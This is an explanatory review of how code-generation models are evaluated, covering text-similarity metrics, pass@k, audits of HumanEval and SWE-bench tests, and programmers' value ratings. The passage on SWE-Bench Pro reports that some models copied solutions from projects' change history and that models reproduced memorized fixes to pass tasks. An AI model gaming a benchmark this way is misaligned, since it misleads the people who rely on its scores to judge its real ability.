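The gap between 0.58 and 0.97 comes partly from averaging. Naik scored the answers of ten language models on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. BLEU scores for single answers had a standard deviation of 21 points. If those deviations are mostly random, the average over HumanEval's 164 problems varies by only about 21/√164, or 1.6 points. Most of the models' averages differed by much more than that. In Naik's reported figures, the models' average BLEU scores and HumanEval pass rates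 have a correlation of 0.96.

BLEU agrees much less closely with test results for single answers. *MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for individual HumanEval answers in Python, all written by a version of Codex, and found a correlation of 0.27. BLEU would have worked quite well for choosing among models but badly for deciding whether to trust a piece of code.

Averaging scores over many tasks removes only errors that cancel out. If a model consistently writes good code in a different style from the reference, it loses points on almost every task, and a larger benchmark does not correct the error. Naik's MBPP results may include an example. CodeQwen had the highest average BLEU of the ten models, 31.7, and passed 61.9% of the tasks, while GPT-3.5 had an average BLEU of 24.6 and passed 78.6%.

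### Five models and sixteen graders

*Out of the BLEU* is the most careful test of whether the model with the highest text-similarity score is the one programmers would pick. Evtikhiev and Sokolov used CoNaLa, a benchmark of Stack Overflow programming questions whose answers are mostly one line of Python. They collected five models' answers to 472 questions. One model was a simple baseline, and three were versions of tranX, a code generator from 2018. The first version trained on CoNaLa alone. The second also trained on a larger, automatically collected set of Stack Overflow answers, and the third added a step that reranks the model's best guesses. The fifth model was Codex, which received three worked examples and no special training.

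Sixteen people, all doing research in software engineering at the time, graded the answers without knowing where each came from. The researchers mixed in the reference solutions as well. The grades measure helpfulness:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the problem |
| 1 | Contains something relevant, but writing the code from scratch is easier |
| 2 | Useful, but needs significant changes |
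| 3 | Needs slight changes |
| 4 | Solves the problem |

Each answer received about 4.5 grades, and an algorithm combined them into one. Evtikhiev and Sokolov then multiplied the human averages by 25 to put them on the same 100-point scale as the metrics:

| Model | Human grade | BLEU | chrF | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.74 | 12.37 | 17.51 | 30.97 |
| tranX | 26.69 | 28.58 | 28.30 | 33.02 |
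| tranX, more training data | 35.22 | 31.48 | 31.14 | 34.07 |
| tranX, reranked | 40.10 | 33.14 | 32.67 | 34.33 |
| Codex | 59.85 | 33.04 | 42.84 | 46.58 |

The programmers gave Codex 59.85 and the reranked tranX 40.10 (2.4 and 1.6 on the original scale), but the two models' BLEU scores were almost the same, at 33.04 and 33.14. A likely reason is that the tranX models were trained on CoNaLa's own answers and imitated their style, while Codex wrote Python in a different style. CodeBLEU ranked Codex clearly first but did not distinguish between the three versions of tranX, although their human grades ranged from 27 to 40. Only chrF, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which are general-purpose text scores, ranked all five models in the programmers' order with clear gaps between them.

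The models are now only of historical interest, but the reason for the tie probably matters more today, because code from a current general-purpose model is even less likely to match the style of a particular reference solution.

One CoNaLa task shows what a middling BLEU score can mean. The task was to concatenate the list of strings `['a', 'b', 'c']`, which the reranked tranX did with `''.join(['a','b','c'])`. The baseline model produced this:

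```python
set(['a','b','b'])
```

The generated code makes a set instead of joining the strings and copies the list incorrectly, but its BLEU score is 48.09 because its brackets, quotation marks and commas match those in the reference.

Evtikhiev and Sokolov use the example to question averaging BLEU scores at all. Suppose every answer from one model is about this bad and scores 50, while half of another model's answers score 100 and the rest score 0. Both models average 50, but the second writes perfect code half the time. Averaging BLEU makes sense only if each extra point means the same gain in quality, and there is no reason to think it does.

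### How large a difference means something

Five models give only ten pairs, too few to estimate how often a metric picks the wrong model. Evtikhiev and Sokolov therefore built synthetic models, a method borrowed from research on code summaries. They took one model's answers and replaced the 1% with the lowest human grades with the highest-graded answers any model had given to the same questions. They repeated this with larger shares, up to 30%, and also replaced good answers with bad ones. This produced about 80 models and more than 3,000 pairs without further grading.

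They then tested each pair of models with a paired bootstrap, which draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates both models' scores. This is repeated 1,000 times, and the difference counts as significant if the same model comes out ahead in at least 95% of the draws. They ran the test once on the metric's scores and once on the human grades. A mismatch is a pair where only one test finds a significant difference, or where both do but different models come out ahead.

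| Metric | Mismatches, all CoNaLa pairs | Mismatches, CoNaLa pairs 5 to 10 points apart | Mismatches, all Hearthstone pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 17.95% | 12.0% | 45.1% |
| CodeBLEU | 16.53% | 5.8% | 62.5% |
| RUBY | 19.21% | 4.7% | 33.6% |
| METEOR | 14.18% | 9.3% | 42.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 10.69% | 3.7% | 20.9% |
| chrF | 8.49% | 2.8% | 28.3% |

On CoNaLa, chrF disagreed with the programmers about half as often as BLEU or CodeBLEU. RUBY did worst, although it had done well in the study by Tran and colleagues. CoNaLa's one-line answers have little structure to compare, which puts RUBY and CodeBLEU at a disadvantage.

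In about 61% of BLEU's mismatches, the programmers' grades differed significantly but the BLEU scores did not, so a BLEU tie is poor evidence that two models are equally good. Small gaps in BLEU are also often noise. When two models were less than two points apart, the gap was not significant under the bootstrap test in about two thirds of cases. A reported improvement from 29 to 30 is therefore weak evidence without such a test.

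Evtikhiev and Sokolov concluded that on CoNaLa, two models' scores must differ by at least five points before one can be 95% sure that programmers would agree with the ranking. For some metrics, five points isn't enough. Among pairs 5 to 10 points apart, only chrF, ROUGE-L and RUBY disagreed with people less than 5% of the time. BLEU disagreed 12% of the time, and its rate fell below 1% only for gaps of more than 10 points.

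The synthetic models also limit how far the rule applies. They are mixtures of the same five models' answers, and many pairs differ only because one has a few more good answers in place of bad ones, a change most metrics detect. The pairs are weaker evidence about a new model with its own style. Codex and the reranked tranX, two real models that differ by 20 points in human ratings but only 0.1 in BLEU, suggest that such comparisons can go badly wrong.

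The other benchmark was Hearthstone, where a model reads the description of a card from the computer game of that name and writes a Python class that implements it. It has only 66 test cards, and the classes all follow nearly the same outline. Evtikhiev and Sokolov compared two models, leaving out Codex because it reproduced some of the reference classes from memory. Four people graded every answer, and their grades for the two models did not differ significantly (65.5 and 68.2), but the BLEU scores did (69.2 and 74.5).

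On Hearthstone, the researchers put the threshold at two points, yet BLEU disagreed with people on 24% of the pairs two to four points apart and on 27% of those with larger gaps. CodeBLEU's 62.5% comes almost entirely from pairs that only the graders could separate. These figures cover 66 cards and two similar models, so they are weak evidence about any single metric, but they do show that a threshold measured on one benchmark does not carry over to another. Evtikhiev and Sokolov recommend chrF as the standard score for code generation but say it is far from perfect.

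### Comparing vectors instead of text

All of these scores depend on shared text or shared structure. CodeBERTScore, by Zhou and colleagues, instead compares tokens by how they are used. It uses a language model, CodeBERT, to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the code around it. Tokens that play similar roles get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity.

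The calculation matches each token in the answer with the most similar token in the reference and averages these similarities to get precision. It gets recall by matching each reference token with the most similar answer token, and the score combines the two. It skips brackets and punctuation but keeps arithmetic operators. CodeBERT reads the task description before each piece of code, so the description influences the code's vectors, but the description's own tokens aren't compared.

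CodeBERTScore can give `math.sqrt(x)` credit against a reference of `x ** 0.5`, which computes the same square root but shares only the `x`. In another example, the reference finds the position of an item in a list. BLEU and CrystalBLEU both give a higher score to a function that only checks whether the item is in the list than to a correct function with a differently written loop. CodeBERTScore ranks the correct function higher.

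Soft matching can also overrate similarity. Zhou and colleagues show that the tokens of `os.rmdir(folder)` closely match those of `shutil.rmtree(folder)`, since both delete a folder. But `os.rmdir` works only on an empty folder, while `shutil.rmtree` deletes the folder and everything in it. A programmer who swapped one for the other could get an error or lose files. Raw scores are also high for unrelated code. Random pairs of Java snippets averaged 0.78, so Zhou and colleagues offer a rescaled version that is easier to interpret.

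The CodeBERTScore paper compared the metric with the CoNaLa grades answer by answer. Evtikhiev and Sokolov had avoided this because earlier research on translation suggested that a stable score for a single item takes at least 15 grades, and they had an average of 4.5 per answer. With that reservation, CodeBERTScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.674 with the grades, against 0.635 for chrF, 0.604 for BLEU, 0.598 for CrystalBLEU and 0.539 for CodeBLEU.

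Zhou and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, which is easier to interpret. It is the share of pairs of answers to the same question that a metric ranks in the same order as the programmers, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. CodeBERTScore's tau of 0.517 means that it ordered about 76% of the pairs as the programmers did, ignoring ties. The figure is about 74% for chrF and 69% for BLEU, compared with 50% for random guessing.

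### Do these scores track correctness?

Agreement with test results was lower. On HumanEval answers in four programming languages, CodeBERTScore's Spearman correlation with passing the tests ranged from 0.37 to 0.42, and BLEU's from 0.30 to 0.36. Naik later found a correlation of 0.16 between CodeBERTScore and passing on ten models' answers to HumanEval and MBPP. Plain edit similarity, which uses no language model, did slightly better at 0.19.

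Differences between the two studies could explain part of the gap. Naik pooled ten models and two benchmarks and used one general setting of the metric, while Zhou and colleagues tuned theirs for each language on part of the data. Even so, a correlation of 0.16 means the score accounts for less than 3% of the variation in whether an answer passes.

Naik also found that CodeBERTScore mostly orders answers as edit similarity does (Spearman correlation 0.89). The scores kept nearly the same order after Naik replaced all the variable names in the answers with generic ones. But two programs that look alike under different names can still compute different results. Fill C shares five of its six words and operators with the reference, in almost identical surroundings, so CodeBERTScore would presumably rate it very highly.

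Ghosh Paul and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also cast doubt on BLEU. In a 2019 study, it failed to measure functional correctness, and in a 2021 study, higher BLEU scores went with lower correctness. The 0.96 across Naik's ten models therefore does not hold in general.

Ghoummaid and colleagues at Bosch trained a metric, MATCH, on the judgements it should predict. It does not need a reference solution. One language model turns the task description into a vector, another does the same for the code, and a further layer adjusts both vectors. The score is the cosine similarity between them. Training moves the vectors for descriptions closer to those for good code and away from those for bad code. To predict human preference, they trained MATCH on CoNaLa grades that Evtikhiev and Sokolov had collected and tested it on grades held out from training.

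MATCH reached a Pearson correlation of 0.741 with the held-back grades, compared with 0.660 for CodeBERTScore. On Kendall's tau, CodeBERTScore was slightly ahead, 0.577 to 0.568. The comparison somewhat favors MATCH, which was trained on grades from the same people for the same five models, while CodeBERTScore was not. It is unclear whether MATCH would have ranked Codex correctly without training on graded Codex answers. If some answers to a question were in the training set and others in the test set, MATCH could also have learned which questions are hard.

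In this paper, BLEU's correlation with the grades is 0.286, but Zhou and colleagues found 0.604 using the same collection of grades. For chrF the two studies nearly agree, with 0.626 and 0.635. The gap for BLEU probably comes from how each group calculated it for one-line answers, where the treatment of a missing four-token match can decide the whole score. A BLEU score for single answers therefore means little without the exact method used to compute it.

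To score correctness, Ghoummaid and colleagues trained MATCH on test results. On Python answers to HumanEval, its Spearman correlation with passing was about 0.70, compared with 0.42 for CodeBERTScore. On MBPP-Eval, a larger dataset with 15,679 training examples and about 100 tests per task, MATCH's correlation with the share of tests passed was 0.52, and CodeBERTScore's was 0.34. CodeScore, which also learns from test results, got 0.49 when given only the task description and the code.

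These are the best results of any similarity-style score in this group of studies, and both MATCH and CodeScore achieved them by training on thousands of answers that had already been run. They are therefore useful where running code is slow or impossible, provided the new code resembles the training code. With a correlation of 0.52, many broken answers still get high scores, and Ghoummaid and colleagues advise adding unit tests or a compilation check for code that will go into production.

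## What does passing the tests show?

Passing the tests shows that code works correctly on the tested inputs. This is better evidence of correctness than resemblance to a reference solution, and most benchmarks now run the code. But tests can accept incorrect code (a false pass) or reject correct code (a false fail). Audits in 2025 and 2026 found many of both, including in benchmarks that AI companies cite when they launch a model.

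### Why researchers began running the code

Chen and colleagues used Codex's answers to HumanEval to show why they distrusted text similarity. They gave every answer a BLEU score and compared the answers that passed the tests with those that failed within each problem. In the four randomly chosen problems they plotted, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily, and failing answers often scored higher than passing ones.

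An answer that fails a sound test behaves differently from the reference on at least one input, so a high BLEU score for it is misleading. But an answer that passes the tests may still give the wrong result on an input they don't cover.

Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 problems by hand because they had trained Codex on code from 54 million public GitHub projects, which already included solutions to many published exercises. They counted more than ten public collections of answers to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Writing new problems worked as a precaution for Codex, but it stopped working once HumanEval itself was on the internet.

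### One answer or the best of many

The obvious way to calculate pass@k is to draw k answers to each problem and count the problems where at least one passes. Chen and colleagues found that this gives unstable results. They drew a larger number of answers, n (200 in their case), counted the c answers that passed, and used this formula:

```
pass@k = average over all problems of  1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
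```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k answers that contain no passing answer, so one minus the fraction is the chance that a random group contains at least one.

Suppose a model writes ten answers to a problem and three pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 0.30, which is the share of answers that passed. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five answers from ten, and 21 of them use only the seven failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For k = 8, the result is exactly 1, since any eight of the ten must include a pass.

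Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut of calculating pass@5 directly from the observed pass rate of 0.30, as 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83, is biased. If a model's true chance of passing is 0.30, its true pass@5 is 0.83, but the true chance is unknown and has to be estimated from a batch of ten answers, which might contain two passes or five. Averaged over many such batches, the shortcut gives about 0.76, while the formula gives 0.83. The formula's 0.92 from a single batch is a noisy estimate that becomes useful when averaged over many problems.

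Pass@1 measures how often a developer who asks for code and reads one answer gets a solution that passes the tests. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that autocomplete should show a single completion to avoid overwhelming the user. With a larger k, the score reflects what happens when someone who already has the tests picks the best of the k answers. That fits a developer who wrote the tests first and lets a program retry until they pass, but few people work that way when they want a line completed.

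A version of Codex with extra training on stand-alone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one answer per problem. With 100 answers per problem and the tests used to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing without the tests, by taking the answer whose tokens had the highest average probability under the model. This solved 44.5%, only about a sixth of the gain they got by choosing with the tests.

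The best temperature also depends on k. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied answers help when only one of 100 has to be right. A team that tunes the temperature for pass@100 therefore makes the model worse for someone who sees only one answer.

The formula is still in use, for instance in *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a system for writing code in several languages. Its developers also track CodeBLEU during training because it changes more smoothly than a pass rate, but they never use it to choose between models. Newer benchmarks with long tasks mostly report pass@1. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports it for the benchmark DeepSWE, where each system attempts every task four times.

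### Two tests for `mean`

The four fills for `mean` show how much a pass depends on the test. Suppose a benchmark has only the first test in this table:

| Test | Fill A | Fill B | Fill C | Fill D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mean([2, 4]) == 3` | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `mean([1, 2]) == 1.5` | pass | pass | fail (returns 1) | fail (returns 2) |

With the first test alone, all four fills pass, so a model that wrote all of them would have a pass@1 of 1.00 on this problem. With both tests, only A and B pass, and the model's pass@1 is 0.50. The two tests together separate A and B from the two buggy fills but do not distinguish A from B.

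Adding tests does not help if they only check inputs that the wrong fills handle correctly. C and D return the right answer whenever the average is a whole number, so both would pass a thousand tests like the first. Tests that run every line can also miss errors. The tests `mean([2, 4]) == 3` and `mean([]) == 0.0` together execute the whole function, and all four fills pass them.

### Bad code that passes

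One HumanEval problem asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorts the elements and then turns them into a set, a Python collection that does not preserve order. On the original test inputs, the order happened to come out right. With `[6, 8, 1]` as both lists, it comes out wrong. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, where they set out to find how many wrong answers like this had passed the tests.

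Their tool, EvalPlus, gives ChatGPT the reference solution and asks for inputs that might expose a faulty program, about 30 per problem. A program then generates up to a thousand variations of these, for example by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. The expected result is what the reference solution returns. Some variations are invalid for the problem, so Liu and colleagues wrote explicit conditions for 83 of the 164 problems, such as "n must be positive", and discarded inputs that broke them. By their count, this raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.

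They ran 26 models on the old and new tests. These are the scores of the four strongest, with one answer per problem and no randomness:

| Model | Original tests | With EvalPlus tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

About one in seven of GPT-4's passes were false, compared with about one in seventeen for Phind-CodeLlama, which moved from last place in the table to second once the false passes were removed. Weak tests therefore inflate some models' scores more than others, enough to change the ranking. These models are long out of date, but the weakness is in the tests, so the original tests also inflate the scores of newer models. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of coding dialogues, uses the EvalPlus tests for this reason. It also uses the EvalPlus version of MBPP, which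 averages 105 tests per task instead of 3.

Liu and colleagues also tried to find out how few tests would be enough. When they picked tests to run every branch of the reference solution, they kept about 11 per problem, and GPT-4 still scored 86.0%, close to its original score. When they picked tests that had caught wrong answers from other models, they needed about 14, and GPT-4 fell to 78.7%. With about 16 tests chosen using all their criteria, it scored 78.0%, within two points of its score on the full 764.

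EvalPlus takes its expected results from the reference solutions, so those have to be right. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions and rewrote them. Five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, three were too slow, and ten had faulty logic. One of those ten, which checks whether a date is valid, is missing a pair of brackets, so Python groups the conditions incorrectly and the function rejects 31 December. None of the original tests included such a date.

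### Weak tests in real projects

SWE-bench, the benchmark of GitHub issues, gives a model an issue and the code as it was before the fix. The model writes a patch, which is a set of edits, without seeing the tests that will be used to grade it. Those tests come from the developers' own pull request, the proposed change that fixed the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and must pass after the patch. The second group passed before the patch and must still pass, which catches damage to unrelated features.

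Developers write such tests to check their own fix and have no reason to anticipate every wrong fix that someone else might submit. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, tested the effect of this on SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699. They studied the passing patches of three automated tools from that period. The grader runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

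Then they had a language model write tests on which a tool's patch and the developers' patch give different results. The model succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. A patch that gives different results can still be correct, since an issue often leaves details open. They examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. Combining both checks, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by a little over six percentage points.

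One of the wrong patches is for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Users had reported that creating a point with ordinary coordinates could crash with the message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The crash happened only in a mode that switches off automatic simplification. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The tool CodeStory skipped the check in that mode, which stopped the crash but also made the program accept points whose coordinates really are imaginary, a case that no test in the benchmark covers.

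*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write tests for the parts of the code that a fix affects. GPT-5 also wrote deliberately wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and then more tests to catch them. Of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best systems on the public leaderboard, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. An earlier effort, UTBoost, had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the number of false passes found depends heavily on how thorough the search is.

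Yu, Cao and colleagues read 100 of the newly rejected patches. Almost half contained a logic error, and another 35 handled the main case but missed other cases. They also found that harder tasks don't come with better tests. Their new tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and by 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

Some of the 19.8% may be good code. The researchers found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to details of the reference solution, and had to correct them. Their showcase example is also debatable. A task for Django, a web framework, asked developers to change how the program passes a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, so the reference solution first converts the password to text. Twenty-five patches without this conversion passed the old tests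 but failed a new one that uses a number as the password. Yu, Cao and colleagues call those patches wrong, and a site with a numeric password setting would have trouble with them. But the issue, as they summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, so the new test arguably checks a detail known only from the reference solution.

### Good code that fails

Suppose the developer who wrote `mean` had also added a helper function called `safe_divide`, and the test file imported it by name. A model with no information about `safe_divide` couldn't pass, so all four fills would fail, including A and B.

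OpenAI tried to remove this problem when it selected the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, but it succeeded only in part. In February 2026 the company published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

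The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was what OpenAI calls narrow tests, which enforce implementation details that the task leaves open. One task is to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read the type labels that programmers attach to variables and show them in diagrams. The developers' solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so if a patch solves the problem without a function of that name, the import fails before any test runs.

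Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for features that the task description leaves out. In one SymPy task, the developers fixed three issues in a single pull request. The benchmark gives the model the text of only one issue, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the issue they had been given and failed on the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were the ones most likely to be faulty. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved every other task would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure very little further improvement.

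### When the model has seen the answer

A model can pass even an unfair test if it has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, whose code, release notes and fixes all end up in training data.

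To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini, given only a task's ID, wrote the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

Memorization and unfair tests compound each other. A model that has seen the Pylint fix can supply the required function name, `get_annotation`, while a better model that hasn't seen it fails. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

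HumanEval has a similar problem. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who compared performance on the HumanEval and MBPP problems most and least similar to a model's training data. The gaps ranged from 32% to 62.5%.

### Four faults in SWE-Bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. In July it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents with access to each project's code then examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, counting 200 as broken. Engineers separately reviewed the same 286, five to a task, and counted 249 as broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

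The audit sorts the faults into four types. The first two are the narrow and wide tests of February under new names:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect on a model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct code fails because it differs in a detail the prompt leaves open | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | Correct code fails because hidden tests check an unstated requirement | Too low |
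| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete code passes | Too high |
| Misleading prompt | Code that follows the prompt fails | Too low |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt from the OpenLibrary project. The task description asked for one space, but the hidden test expected two. Such a task penalises a model for following instructions and would reward a careless model that typed two spaces.

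Three of the four faults lower scores, yet the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only sound tasks would score at most 70%, so the best models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Low-coverage tests explain some of this. The agents found low-coverage tests in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. Lucky guesses and memory may explain more. Some models also copied the solution from the project's recorded history of changes, which led the analytics firm Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark in June, according to The Decoder.

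A second audit shows that the errors don't cancel out. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that the company Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations on them, and had a model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The benchmark's tests had accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. At those rates, a model that truly solves 60% of tasks would score 49% and one that solves 80% would score 62.5%, so a real gap of 20 points would shrink to 13.5.

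Datacurve has an interest in the result because it makes DeepSWE, a rival benchmark, and reports error rates of 0.3% and 1.1% for its own tests. The error rates it reports for SWE-Bench Pro also can't hold for the whole benchmark, at least not for models that don't cheat. If they did, a model that solved every task would score only 76%, less than the best models achieved. Still, both audits found that false fails were the more common error.

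### Better tests

Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the old scores with the broken tasks excluded. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that lists the tasks reviewers removed, the unstated details the tests require and the precautions against leaks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset. Launch announcements provide much less. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's of Claude Opus 4.7 both mention signs of memorization in a footnote to their benchmark scores.

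Some newer benchmarks avoid recycled tests. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's 113 tasks are original, their solutions have never been part of the public projects, and its hand-written tests check what a program does instead of how it does it. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has an AI agent follow recipes from experts to write tests that suit each submitted solution. An unusual function name then no longer matters, but the score depends on how well the agent writes the tests. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) scores solutions against a weighted list of requirements and gives zero to any that miss an essential one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5% in October 2026.

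The choice of tests can decide which system leads. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, although neither system had changed.

Even flawless tests would be evidence only about the behaviour they check. Fill A and Fill B get the same mark, as would an unreadable version of `mean`. Slow or insecure code also passes unless a test checks speed or security. Project maintainers do consider readability, speed and security, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would reject many patches that pass.

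## Why do programmers value some code that fails its tests?

Programmers often find failing code useful because repairing it takes less time than writing the code themselves. A test checks only whether the code works, so Fill D, the `mean` completion with the unwanted `round`, scores zero, the same as an empty answer, even though deleting one call repairs it.

An answer saves roughly the time needed to write the code from scratch, minus the time spent reading the answer, finding the fault and fixing it. Suppose the last line of `mean` takes 20 seconds to type. If reading Fill D takes five seconds and deleting `round` takes another five, the answer saves ten seconds. Fill C needs an even smaller fix, but the programmer must first notice the extra slash. If one programmer in ten misses it and later spends half an hour tracing a wrong average, that debugging adds about three minutes per use,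 nine times as long as typing the line.

### Forty-six programmers and 290 answers

Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, asked programmers how much they valued code that fails its tests. They recruited 49 professionals from a large technology company and dropped three who answered very quickly and did worse than chance. The other 46 gave 552 ratings, covering 290 answers to 60 HumanEval problems. The answers came from five models of the time, three versions of Codex and two small CodeGen models.

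For each problem, a participant saw the task description, the unit tests, the reference solution and one model's answer. The solution and the answer appeared in random order without labels, and the participant first rated accuracy by judging whether they did the same thing. The participant was then shown which one came from the model and rated its value as a starting point, from not even wanting to see the suggestion to definitely accepting it. Finally, the participant rated how much effort it would take to turn the model's answer into a correct solution like the reference. All three ratings used five-point scales.

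The value programmers saw in code correlated more strongly with low effort (Pearson's r = 0.94) than with accuracy (r = 0.87), and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Dibia and colleagues conclude that saving effort matters to programmers at least as much as correctness.

They then compared the value ratings with the test results. Of the 77 answers that passed, only two (3%) scored below 3 ("somewhat useful"). Of the 213 that failed, 90 (42%) scored 3 or higher. So the programmers found 165 of the 290 answers at least somewhat useful, and more than half of those had failed the tests. One failing answer, to a problem about counting even and odd numbers, needed only a short addition to take the absolute value of the input.

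The 42% figure depends on which problems were in the study. Dibia and colleagues wanted cases where tests and edit similarity disagree, so they chose HumanEval problems based on the strongest Codex model's answers. They took 20 problems where the answer passed but looked unlike the reference, 20 where it failed but looked similar, and 20 where the two measures agreed. The measures therefore disagreed on two thirds of the selected problems, compared with 30% of this model's answers across all of HumanEval. The failures in the study probably included more near misses than a random sample would have, so the share of failures that were useful was probably lower than 42% across HumanEval as a whole.

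Among the automatic measures, passing the tests correlated most strongly with value, at about 0.62, followed by edit similarity at 0.48 and BLEU at 0.36. The selection of cases probably lowered the first two figures, because it left out many of the easy cases on which both measures agree with the programmers.

### Partial credit for near misses

Since passing code was almost always valuable, and failing code was more valuable when it resembled the reference, Dibia and colleagues combined the two measures:

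```
combined = min(1, pass + edit similarity)
```

Here `pass` is 1 if the answer passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The formula caps the sum at 1, so a passing answer scores exactly 1 however much it differs from the reference. A failing answer scores its edit similarity to the reference. Dibia and colleagues compare this to hinge loss, a machine learning rule that penalises wrong classifications by their distance from the boundary but treats all correct ones alike.

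The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with value. The researchers devised the formula after looking at these same ratings, so 0.70 may be slightly too high, although the formula has no adjustable weights to tune to the data.

For the four fills, with both of the tests for `mean`, the scores are:

| Fill | Passes | Edit similarity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (same as reference) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
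| B (temporary variable) | 1 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| C (floor division) | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| D (rounded result) | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The formula fixes the worst fault of edit similarity, which was ranking the correct Fill B last. But it gives Fill C close to the maximum score and ranks it above Fill D, whose bug is much easier to see.

This matters when comparing models. Suppose one model passes 60 tasks out of 100, and its failures have an average edit similarity of 0.3. Its combined score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. A second model passes 50, but its failures average 0.8, so it scores 0.90. That score is the same whether the failures are like Fill C or Fill D. A programmer might well prefer the second model if they are like Fill D, but if they are like Fill C, the programmer gets fewer correct answers and more hidden bugs.

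Programmers mostly gave low value ratings to answers that failed the tests and looked unlike the reference solution, but their ratings of failed answers that looked similar to it were spread across the whole scale. Dibia and colleagues suggest that evaluators who can collect only a few human ratings should collect them for this second group. They also recommend a score combining passing and similarity for choosing which model to deploy, but they would look at the two separately to find out what is wrong with a model.

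### Why counting edits predicts effort badly

Edit similarity correlated less strongly with the effort ratings (0.48) than passing the tests did (0.62), even though it counts the changes needed to reach the reference solution and so ought to predict repair effort better. Dibia and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and leave it for further research.

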